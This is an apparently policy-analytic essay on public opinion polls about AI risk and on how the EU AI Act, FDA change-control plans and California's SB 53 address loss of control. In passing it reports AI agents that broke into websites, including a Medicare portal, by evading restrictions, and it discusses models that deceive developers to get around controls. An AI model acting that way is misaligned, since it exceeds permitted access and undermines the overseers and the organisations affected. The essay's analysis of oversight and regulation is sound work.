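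Surveys can also miss an incident's effect. Quinnipiac's figure was 55% in March and 53% in September, but it could have fallen to 48% by June and then risen after the break-in. The incident would then have raised it by five points, even though the two surveys showed little change.

A pollster who happened to be interviewing a random sample when the news broke could measure its effect better by comparing people who answered the day before with people who answered the day after. Both groups would have lived through the same job cuts and election campaign, so the news would be the most likely reason for any difference. But this method would measure only the immediate reaction, not whether the fear lasted.

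### Do films create the fear?

Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, mentioned *The Terminator* when he explained his worries about AI to Ortutay and Sanders. "People relate to that," he said. Some people conclude from remarks like this that the public has confused films with reality.

*The Terminator* came out in 1984, so it can't explain why concern rose by 14 points in the few months after ChatGPT appeared. Theusch himself put the possible loss of his job first, and only 8% of the people whose metaphors Cheng and colleagues collected compared AI to any kind of robot.

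In two polls, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were more worried about it. In the survey from the end of 2024, 49% of them were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of everyone. In Quinnipiac's March poll, half of them were very concerned about AI, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. This suggests that the fear is not mainly a confusion with fiction, since knowing more about AI should reduce that confusion. The evidence is modest, because people rated their own knowledge and some were surely overconfident.

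Films probably influence how people interpret the news. A report that agents escaped from a test is easier to remember, and perhaps more frightening, for someone who already knows a story about machines that turn on their makers. Films would then be one of the things that amplify fear of an event they did not cause.

### Does industry publicity create it?

The other charge is that AI companies spread the fear themselves, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful and valuable. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, describes the public as "buying" what AI leaders say about the destruction of humanity. The companies have a financial motive, since OpenAI and Anthropic were planning in June to sell shares to the public.

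The experiments support part of this charge. Warnings make people's views more negative, at least for a few minutes, and most Americans had heard the warnings of September 2026. Company leaders also get far more attention than academics who say the same thing.

Most Americans distrust the company leaders who are said to have persuaded them of the danger, so the public is unlikely to be just repeating what the companies say. These leaders' warnings can still be persuasive, because people may reason that things must be bad if even the manufacturer admits it.

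The polls over time are a greater difficulty for the view that publicity is the main cause of the fear. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, 61% of Americans already thought that AI could threaten civilisation. Polling ended on 15 May, the day before Sam Altman told Congress about his concerns and asked for regulation. Warnings had already been in the news, including an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute that demanded a six-month pause in AI research. Elon Musk had signed it, so some of the warnings came from within the industry. After three more years of warnings, including especially prominent ones in September 2026, 62% of voters thought AI could get out of control. The two polls asked different questions, but a fear caused mainly by publicity should have grown more.

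The companies did not stage the break-in for attention. Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to make it public, and OpenAI then had to explain why it had lost track of its own agents.

Concern about jobs has also grown, without needing much talk of extinction. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%, a larger increase than in the general expectation of harm. People can form that opinion from news of layoffs or from their own workplace.

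## From fear to demands for rules

Most Americans want rules for AI, but only a minority want to halt its development. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 91% said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems. "Guardrails" is a vague term, but 86% also supported a more specific proposal to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% opposed it.

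Quinnipiac also offered four options for the pace of development. 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems, in both cases until someone can evaluate their safety. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that 14% would keep the current pace and 5% would speed up. 최's *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차* reports that Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September. President Trump and the heads of large technology companies announced a voluntary safety agreement two days later, so the answers cannot be a reaction to it.

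In the AP-NORC poll from the same week, about eight in ten adults called human control of AI a highly important aim for the government. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). CBS News found that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely. Most wanted it to slow down, with companies and the government sharing the job of managing it.

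The most detailed questions come from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. Of these, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. The institute recruited participants from panels of online volunteers, and Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* (2023) describes the institute as favouring a cautious approach to AI. The table lists the main demands roughly from mild to severe.

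| Demand | For | Against | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards, even if development slows | 86% | 9% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | 86% | 6% | AI Policy Institute |
| Required rather than voluntary review of the most capable models before release | 65% | 22% | AI Policy Institute |
| No AI smarter than humans until companies can show they control it | 82% | 8% | AI Policy Institute |
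| Slower development or a halt until someone can evaluate safety | 77% | 19% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| A halt until someone can evaluate safety | 30% | 66% chose another option | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| A ban on more powerful systems, instead of safety standards | 21% | 66% | AI Policy Institute |

The 82% and the 30% look contradictory, because a rule against building smarter-than-human AI before companies can control it is also a kind of halt. Voters may find it easier to forbid something that does not exist yet. The form of the question also matters, because survey participants tend to agree with statements. The 82% agreed with a single statement, while the 30% chose a halt from a list that included a milder option.

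### How many people want a ban

Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternatives. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between pairs drawn from three policies: a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, mandatory safety and security standards, and no regulation, with users alone responsible for anything illegal.

Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. They also preferred standards to no regulation, by 78% to 8%. These results suggest that most voters would accept a ban only if they could get nothing milder. A campaigner who quoted only the 63% could still claim that most voters want to ban more powerful AI, and an industry lobbyist could use the 21% to claim that hardly anyone does.

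The wording somewhat favoured standards, because that option specified measures to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons and to stop AI from evading human control, which few people would reject. But voters also preferred government-led standards to company-led ones, by 62% to 24%, in a question where both options were standards.

The institute found a similar pattern for data centres. Fifty-seven percent would ban one from their area if the alternative was a data centre with no rules for its AI systems. When the alternative had safety rules and job protections, 38% still preferred the ban.

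### A demand that predates the agents

Most American voters already wanted slower AI development in 2023, when chatbots were new and few people had heard of AI agents. In a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute that July, 72% preferred slowing AI down and 8% preferred speeding it up, according to Axios. After three years of rapid progress and several break-ins, Quinnipiac found similar figures, with 77% for slowing or stopping and 5% for going faster, although its questions were different.

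Support for regulation has risen slowly. The share of Americans who said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% wanted more regulation in October 2026, up six points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less. In two surveys by the University of Pennsylvania, 65% said in spring 2026 that the government had done too little, and 68% said so in June and July. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) treats that difference as no change.

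Willingness to accept a ban has grown faster. In January 2025, 48% preferred a ban on more powerful systems to no regulation, and 18% preferred no regulation, according to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. By June 2026, the share preferring a ban had risen 15 points, while support for no regulation had hardly changed, so the gain came from people who had been unsure. The later survey covered only likely voters and may have used different wording, which could account for part of the increase.

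In the summer survey from Pennsylvania, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little, a gap of 22 points. The gap on the off switch was only 5 points, with 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans in favour. The larger gap may reflect views of the president more than views of AI, because "too little" is a criticism of the government in office, and a Republican who wants an off switch may not want to criticise a Republican president.

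### An experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment in December 2025 to find out which features of a law matter most to people. They recruited 14,239 adults from online panels, at least 2,000 in each of seven countries, with quotas for age, gender and education.

Each person compared nine pairs of proposed regulations: three pairs about AI at work, three about AI in policing and three about AI in war. Every proposal had three features, and a computer set each one at random:

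- its aim was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI
- either government authorities or technology firms would develop it
- it would apply at either the national or the international level

Before each set of three pairs, participants read a short account of the benefits and risks of AI in that field. They then chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7.

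People chose a proposal about 12 percentage points more often if it aimed for safety rather than innovation. They also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but these preferences were only about a quarter as strong. The preference for safety was much the same for AI in work, policing and war. For AI at work, participants had no clear preference between governments and firms.

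The 12-point gap understates the preference for safety when the two proposals had different aims. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so those pairs could not contribute to the gap. The gap in the other 57% must therefore have been about 21 points (12 ÷ 0.57), which means the safety proposal won by roughly 61% to 39%. That is a clear majority, but well below the 80 or 90% in some American polls.

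Some participants answered carelessly, which would pull the result towards 50%. Participants chose the first-listed proposal 56% of the time, and about 39% failed a demanding attention check. Neither problem can create a preference for safety, because the computer placed the features at random. Preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed the check.

The table gives the average agreement that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the preferences in each country.

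| Country | AI requires regulation | Safety over innovation | Governments or firms | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Not clear | Governments | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Strong | Governments | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Strong | Governments | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Strong | Governments | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Weaker | Firms, slightly | International |
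| South Africa | 5.07 | Weaker | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Modest | No clear preference | International |

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India put less weight on safety because they hope for economic growth from AI. This is plausible, but seven countries are too few to test it. The Chinese result also depends on the method, since the preference for safety there was distinguishable from chance only when the researchers did not weight the answers to match the population.

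Every proposal in the experiment was a regulation of some kind, so the results are little evidence of whether people want rules at all. That evidence comes from the separate question about whether AI requires regulation, on which every country's average was above the midpoint of 4. The phrase "safety against AI harms" also covers a faulty police camera or an unfair dismissal, as well as a machine that escapes control.

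### Why only part of the result is causal

The 12-point gap is a causal effect, because the computer assigned the aims at random and the safety proposals differed systematically from the others only in their aim.

Lundgren and Tallberg also found that the preference for safety was stronger among people who saw AI as a risk, thought its consequences unpredictable, or expected it to affect them badly. They write that perceptions of AI "shape preferences", but this part of the study cannot show that because it did not randomly assign those perceptions. People who found AI unpredictable may have differed from the other participants in many ways. Anxious people, for instance, might see AI as unpredictable and also prefer safety in laws on any subject. In that case, persuading them that AI is predictable would not change their preference.

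The question about unpredictability is also an imprecise measure of the fear of runaway machines. Participants rated how predictable the consequences of AI are "for human society". A person who trusts engineers to keep every system under control could still call those consequences unpredictable because she doesn't know how AI will affect the job market.

An experiment could settle the matter by giving a random half of participants credible evidence that a system behaves unpredictably and then asking everyone which rules they want.

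### Does more fear lead to more demand?

People who fear AI are more likely to want it regulated. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) groups the 1,330 adults in the spring survey by how they expected AI to affect the United States over ten years. Among those who expected a very negative impact, 83% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 57% of those who expected an equally good and bad impact. The figure was 43% among those who expected a very positive impact, though that group had only 84 people.

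These figures also show that many people want rules without being especially frightened. 42% of participants expected a negative impact, and about 81% of them wanted more regulation. This group made up just over half of all those who wanted more regulation (34 of 65 percentage points). The rest expected mixed or good effects, or were unsure. In the Navigator survey, even 57% of people who said they love AI wanted more regulation of it.

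In the experiments with the imaginary assistant Corion, autonomy made AI seem more harmful but did not increase support for bans. In the polls, most voters ranked a ban well behind safety standards, so a moderate increase in fear may add to demand for standards instead. The videos of disobedient robots, however, did increase opposition to robotics research.

Testing whether fear increases support for milder rules is difficult because support is already so high. If 86% of people want an off switch before they read anything frightening, a frightening story can raise that share by at most 14 points. Researchers would do better to ask how much people would pay for a rule, or which of several rules they would give up last.

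Demand for rules may be able to grow without more fear. Between August 2025 and October 2026, the share of voters who thought AI could get out of control stayed at about 62%, while support for more regulation in Navigator's polls rose six points over most of that period. This is weak evidence, because the two pollsters asked different people different questions.

None of the studies discussed here varied whether people could switch an AI system off or restore an earlier version, and then measured support for rules. The AI Policy Institute's poll shows that voters want an off switch, but not whether having one would satisfy them. Someone who learned that a reliable off switch existed might decide that no further rules were necessary, or might want a law requiring every company to install one. The nearest evidence is the gene-drive survey, but it concerned agricultural insects, which are very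 different from AI.

### Distrust, jobs and misuse

People may also want rules because they distrust AI companies. Three quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of these companies, and in 2023, 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, Axios reported. That distrust would explain why voters prefer required reviews to voluntary ones.

Lundgren and Tallberg's results count against distrust as the main cause. They found no clear connection between trust in technology firms and support for regulation after allowing for perceived risk, age, education and other differences. But if people think AI is risky because they distrust the firms that make it, allowing for perceived risk removes some of the influence of distrust. People who trusted the firms did have a weaker preference for governments over firms as rule-makers, so distrust may affect whom people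 want to write the rules more than whether they want rules.

Americans don't have much faith in politicians either. In the AP-NORC poll, according to Labow, 39% said they could trust neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats to do it better and 21% the Republicans. Navigator Research asked people to pick up to three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Nearly half (48%) picked independent experts from outside government and industry, and a third picked a new federal agency. Only 21% picked AI companies, and the same share picked an international organisation.

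Concern about jobs is another likely motive, since protecting workers mattered to about as many people in the AP-NORC poll as human control did. CBS News found that worry about job losses was especially common among people who wanted the government to restrict AI. After the November elections, NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) cited a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers.

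Lundgren and Tallberg found no differences in support for regulation between occupations, though support should vary if its main cause were people's fear for their own jobs. They take this as a sign that people in every occupation share the concern. It could equally mean that concern about jobs has little effect on support for regulation. An off switch also wouldn't protect a truck driver's job if the employer bought a self-driving truck that worked perfectly.

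Fear of misuse is harder to separate from fear of the machine, because one rule can address both. A safety test before release may show both that a model helps people make weapons and that it evades its supervisors. Pollsters often combine the two fears. The AI Policy Institute included both in its description of safety standards, and Navigator listed cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and "AI threatening humanity" as a single concern, which 44% chose as one of their top two. Since more Americans worry about people using AI to do harm than about autonomous agents, fear of misuse probably accounts for a good part of the demand for standards. The demand for human control seems closer to fear of the machine, but people who distrust AI companies may also mean that someone other than those companies should have control.

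Opposition to new local data centres has grown for reasons that seem to have little to do with these fears. It rose from 49% to 61% between the spring and summer of 2026, while expectations of AI and views on its regulation stayed about the same. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports that frequent users of AI were less negative about its effects on the country than people who never used it, but opposed data centres almost as often. Some people may vote to pause construction because they object to noise or higher electricity bills, so campaigners would be wrong to assume that everyone who does so fears runaway machines.

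### Is the support cheap?

People can tell a pollster that AI should be safe without giving anything up. Sceptics of these polls argue that support would shrink if the questions included what people would have to give up. The off-switch question, for example, does not include any drawback.

Other pollsters have asked people to weigh safety against staying ahead in AI, and most still chose safety. In April 2026 the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules for AI and keeping America's lead over China. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). More Republicans favoured the rules than opposed them, though by a smaller margin than Democrats did. In a Fox News poll in December 2025, eight in ten voters chose careful development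 to manage risks over rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In Quinnipiac's September poll, 81% put safety ahead of leading the innovation race.

These answers show that support does not collapse when a poll mentions a drawback, but the drawbacks were mild. Slower development is hardly a drawback to the 64% of Americans who already think AI is developing too fast. Losing a lead over China would hurt the country as a whole, but few people can picture how it would affect them. None of these polls tried the harder test of naming a drawback that participants would feel personally, such as paying ten dollars more a month for a chatbot or waiting three more years for a new cancer drug.

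Lundgren and Tallberg's participants also had to make a trade-off, because a proposal could promote safety or innovation but not both. Their result of roughly 61% to 39% is probably a better guide than the 81%, at least to how firmly people hold the preference. But it covers seven countries, and the preference was stronger than average in the United States.

### China and the hope of cures

In the same Quinnipiac poll, 69% also said it was important to compete with China on AI, so at least half of all participants must have thought both that safety comes first and that competition matters. CBS News found that most people thought the United States must develop AI faster than China.

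Americans' concern about leading the world in AI is widespread but not very intense. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead, 34% thought it somewhat important, and 22% thought it not too important or not important at all. Only 26% of adults under 30 thought it extremely or very important, compared with 56% of those aged 65 and over. The share was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats. Politicians who warn that rules would let China win can therefore expect more sympathy from older people and Republicans than from the young.

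Medicine is the benefit people most expect from AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about 13 areas of life, and medical research was the only one where more people expected a good effect (57%) than a bad one (16%). In the Navigator survey, half of respondents chose health and science as one of the two things about AI that made them most hopeful.

CBS attributes the small support for a complete stop to these hopes and the wish to compete. This is a reasonable guess, since a halt would delay cures as well as dangers. Pollsters could easily check it by asking whether people would support a halt that exempted medical research, but the CBS report does not describe such a question.

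### What voters do about it

People can support a rule without caring enough to vote for it. Navigator Research asked Americans to pick the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. The share who picked AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October. No other issue gained as much, but inflation was still far ahead at 61%, followed by jobs and the economy (44%) and health care (41%).

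The timing suggests that the summer's break-ins and the September warnings made AI seem more urgent, but election candidates were also campaigning on data centres and jobs at the time. Over the same ten months, the share of people who wanted more regulation rose much less, so many of those who moved AI up their list had probably wanted rules already.

ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026) reports that in exit polls in November, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a decisive or main factor in their choice. This is much higher than the 21% from a month earlier, and the two figures do not fit well together. Voters may have taken more interest as election day approached, and they may not have had to rank AI against other issues. The question also covered data centres, which many voters opposed whatever they thought of AI. The 56% needs confirmation, because the article does not name the organisation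 behind the exit polls and dates the Hugging Face break-in to September instead of July.

The same article reports that groups in favour of regulation spent $44.4 million, while groups that supported the industry spent $27.9 million. Some backers of the pro-regulation groups feared human extinction, but their campaign concentrated on lost jobs, children's safety online and noisy data centres near people's homes, which suggests that the campaigners thought these issues would win votes.

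## How far existing rules answer the fear

Some of the rules people ask for already exist, but lawmakers wrote most of them for products with a fixed purpose, not for a machine that might escape control. The broadest is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as programs that rank job applicants or act as safety components in certain products. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, like those behind chatbots.

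### Systems that keep learning

The European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the Act's definitions, defines an AI system as one that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" means a system counts as AI even if it stops learning when it goes on sale. The definition therefore depends more on autonomy than on learning, much as people's reactions did in the experiments and the German survey.

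A high-risk system has to pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. It needs a new one after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters what the system is for. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial if the provider fixed them in advance and wrote them into the technical documentation.

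If a program that ranks job applicants adjusts the weight it gives to work experience every month, within limits its provider has documented, it needs no new assessment. If it also learns to use postcodes in a way that disadvantages an ethnic group, the documented limits do not cover the change. The provider then has to have the program assessed again, which can happen only if somebody notices the change.

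The person who assesses a high-risk AI system under the EU AI Act will usually work for its provider. The Act lists eight fields of high-risk use, and in seven of them Article 43 has providers assess their own systems without an outside body. In the eighth, biometrics, an outside body must take part if the provider has not fully applied official technical standards. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other fields.

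Systems that keep learning are also prone to feedback loops. If a program sends more police to one district, officers will record more crime there, and if the program learns from those records, it will send still more police. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers to eliminate such loops or reduce them as far as possible, but it doesn't specify how much bias is acceptable. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also find legal shortcomings in the article's provisions on robustness.

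These provisions apply to few of the machines that people worry about most, because most chatbots' weights stay fixed between updates.

### A medical device that follows a plan

American regulators have a more exact method for medical devices. Normally, a manufacturer that makes a significant change to a device must ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review it again. That works better for a hip implant than for software that could improve every few months. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, explains that such a plan covers what will change, how the manufacturer will make and test each change, and what the benefits and risks are.

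The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives the example of an imaging system that examines pictures during a procedure and highlights spots that may be cancer. The manufacturer wants to retrain the software to work faster, and its plan allows this as long as sensitivity (the share of real lesions the software finds) and specificity (the share of healthy tissue it does not highlight) do not fall below levels set in advance.

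The manufacturer collects new images as the plan prescribes and retrains the software, which now processes images 20% faster. In tests, its accuracy is statistically equivalent to the original's. The manufacturer records the change and can release the new version without asking the FDA again. Later it wants to sell a version for use with a different dose of the imaging drug that comes with the system. The plan does not cover doses, and the change could affect safety, so the manufacturer has to apply for a new review.

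If the faster version had missed too many lesions, the manufacturer would have had to record the failure and keep the old version. Innolitics, a consultancy that reproduces the FDA's December 2024 guidance, lists two further safeguards. The manufacturer must keep the test images separate from the training images, so that the software cannot do well just by memorizing the test images. It must also compare each new version with the previous version and the original.

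Comparing each update with the original software prevents slow decline. Suppose the software starts by finding 95% of lesions, and the plan tolerates a loss of up to two percentage points. If each update loses one point, every version will look acceptable compared with the previous one, but after five updates the software will find only 90%. The third update would fail a comparison with the original because the total loss would be three points.

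The plan is optional, and a manufacturer can instead submit each significant change for review. But Brown and Szewczyk (2025) warn in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that departing from a plan the FDA has authorised may make the device "adulterated" or "misbranded", terms for products that a company may not lawfully sell.

This directly answers the worry that a machine will turn into something nobody approved. It works because the device has one job, the manufacturer can count its mistakes, and a regulator with the power to reject the plan has read it beforehand. But a general-purpose agent has thousands of possible jobs, and nobody can list in advance everything a new version will be able to do.

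### The person with the stop button

The AI Act's rule on human oversight is the part of the law closest to the off switch that most American voters want. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to build high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state. An immediate halt is not always safe, since a surgical robot that froze mid-cut could injure the patient.

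These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them in a package of amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 (a 16-month delay) for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

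A coding agent will not fall under Article 14 of the EU AI Act merely because it is powerful, since the Act classifies systems as high-risk by their use. A separate chapter on general-purpose models requires makers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The code of practice that explains how to do this includes loss of control among these risks, but signing it is voluntary.

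A stop button is useful only if somebody knows when to press it. OpenAI documented the Medicare break-in only in a later review of past agent runs. A better stop button would not have helped in June unless somebody knew what the agent was doing.

People also tend to accept a machine's answer too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of this tendency, but it does not require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. People can know about the bias and still fail to overcome it. In the experiment in which human feedback made AI systems more convincing but no more accurate, the job of the people giving feedback was to judge the answers. A specialist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea", although people do not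 always judge an AI system's decisions well.

A human reviewer can make the results worse. Suppose a program decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer who catches half of these errors but overrules 1% of the 980 correct decisions removes 10 errors and adds about 10, so the total stays at about 20. If the program improves until it makes only two errors, the same reviewer will catch one and add about 10, leaving about 11. The review may still be worthwhile if the errors she catches are much more serious than those she adds, or if applicants value having a person who can explain the decision. But the law's requirement that a human be able to overrule the machine does not guarantee better decisions.

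### What companies have to report

A company that loses control of a machine may be the only one that knows. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, is unusual in naming loss of control as a danger. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them. These include a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls, if the deception occurs outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

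The agent in the Medicare portal injured nobody, so the first definition would not have covered it. The second probably would not have either, because the agent evaded a website's restrictions rather than OpenAI's. If a 15-day limit had applied from 12 August, by which time OpenAI had documented the break-in, the company would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Services Australia. But a report under SB 53 goes to an office in California, which would not necessarily have helped the Australian agency repair its website.

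The EU's definition of a "serious incident" sets a high threshold. The incident must lead to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If an agent entered a hospital's network and left without changing anything, the incident would probably not qualify unless it violated somebody's rights, for instance because the agent read patients' records. Other hospitals would still want to know about such a near miss.

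European law also has a gap at the stage of development when some of the 2026 incidents occurred. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces a clause, presumably written with laboratories in mind, that exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. If an agent broke into a European website during an internal evaluation, lawyers could argue about whether the evaluation had become a real-world test when the agent reached the internet. Ordinary laws on hacking and damages would still apply, but prosecutors would face the same difficulties over intent that they already do.

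Providers have to keep monitoring a system after it goes on sale. According to the lawmakers' explanation on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this lets them deal sooner with risks from systems that continue to learn. It also makes an identifiable company responsible for watching the machine, which is part of accountability. A voluntary agreement, such as the one President Trump and technology companies announced in September 2026, is weaker because a company that breaks it does not break a law.

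### Which models a company can recall

The AI Act distinguishes withdrawing a system from recalling it. Withdrawing it means keeping it from reaching new customers, while a recall is any measure "aiming to achieve" the system's return to the provider, or aiming to take it out of service or disable it. These terms come from ordinary product law and suit a model that runs on its developer's computers, but they fit published weights much less well.

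| After harm comes to light, can the developer ... | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| stop offering it? | Yes | Yes, but other people can go on sharing it |
| disable what people already use? | Yes, often within minutes | No |
| see how people use it? | Largely, within the limits of privacy law | No |
| correct it for everyone? | Yes | Only for people who choose to install the new version |

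A recall only has to *aim* at taking a system out of service, so a developer could arguably meet the definition by asking everyone to delete their copies, even if it recovered none.

The Digital Omnibus recognises the difference, but only in a narrow context. It bans AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if the systems are intended for that purpose or lack adequate safeguards. According to the regulation's preamble, providers who keep "effective control" of a system, for instance through a website, could monitor how people misuse it. Every provider should take reasonable corrective measures when people get around the safeguards, but what is reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system, for example as open source.

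This is fair in that nobody can be expected to do the impossible, but it also means a company that gives up control of its model may have less to do afterwards. Most of the protection then has to come from safeguards built in before release. The preamble expects these to withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification", but someone who has the weights can make such a modification by training the model further until it stops refusing.

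The word "irreversible" appears once in the Act's original definitions, where it describes disruption of critical infrastructure. Whether the disruption is permanent helps determine whether a company must report it after it has happened. The economists' argument for keeping a choice open applies earlier, before anyone takes the permanent step. None of the articles quoted here requires a developer to pass a stricter test or wait longer before publishing a model's weights than before offering the same model online.

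### Did public demand shape the rules?

Governments can adopt a popular rule for reasons unrelated to its popularity. The FDA proposed its change plans in a discussion paper in 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared, so the recent alarm about AI cannot have been the cause. The agency later invited comments on a draft and changed the guidance in response. According to the FDA, the comments largely asked for clarification, such as what "tuning data" meant and which form to submit. Anyone could comment, but people afraid of runaway machines were unlikely to know that they could raise their concerns there.

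The EU's stated reasons for postponing the high-risk duties are also mostly about companies. It cites late technical standards, slow preparation by national authorities and "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected", and refers to consultations with stakeholders. Under the same amendments, companies no longer have to ensure that staff understand the AI systems they work with, but only to take measures to support that understanding. The amendments also postponed the article that deals most directly with human control, the aim that Germans had put first.

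The delay doesn't prove that lawmakers ignored the public. A duty can't protect people if no one knows how to meet it, and the regulation states that the changes should not reduce the level of protection. The official reasons may also leave out political ones. Still, if fear of losing control had strongly influenced this decision, a delay of more than a year should have been harder to pass.

The ban on sexual images looks more like a response to public concern. The regulation describes an "urgent need" for it after "nudification" apps spread, and lawmakers added it to a package otherwise meant mainly to simplify the rules. Australia's government also moved quickly after the Medicare break-in, accepting its review's recommendations 52 days after the prime minister's office first heard of it. Both cases involved a specific harm, and in Australia the victim was the government itself. Two cases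 prove little, but they suggest that lawmakers respond more to an identifiable victim than to widespread worry about the future.

American voters also preferred required reviews of powerful models to voluntary ones, yet the September agreement was voluntary. Politicians may have expected few people to base their votes on the issue. To show that public opinion influences AI law, researchers would need to test across many proposals whether the popular ones pass more often, after accounting for what companies want.

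### Reassurance without control

Critics can make a strong case that these rules comfort people more than they protect them. The European duty to provide human oversight and a stop button has not taken effect, it depends on how a system is used rather than how capable it is, and most providers will check their own compliance. A citizen who hears that the law requires these safeguards may reasonably assume that someone is watching the most powerful systems and can turn them off. That reassurance could even do harm if it made people less inclined to ask for more protection.

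The FDA's method is the best reply to this criticism because, under it, people already decide in advance how far a machine may change. Some of it could carry over to general-purpose agents. Nobody can list everything an agent will learn, but a developer can list the networks and accounts it may use and the actions that need a person's approval. An outside body could review that list, test whether the limits hold, and require a new review before the developer loosens them.

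Such a list would not help with published weights, because whoever runs a copy sets its permissions. A regulator can be sure of having any influence over those weights only before they are published.

Human oversight is easier to improve. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of ordinary bags and recording how many they spot. Regulators could test the overseers of high-risk AI in the same way, by adding known errors to the output they check. Europe has until December 2027 to decide how many errors an overseer may miss.
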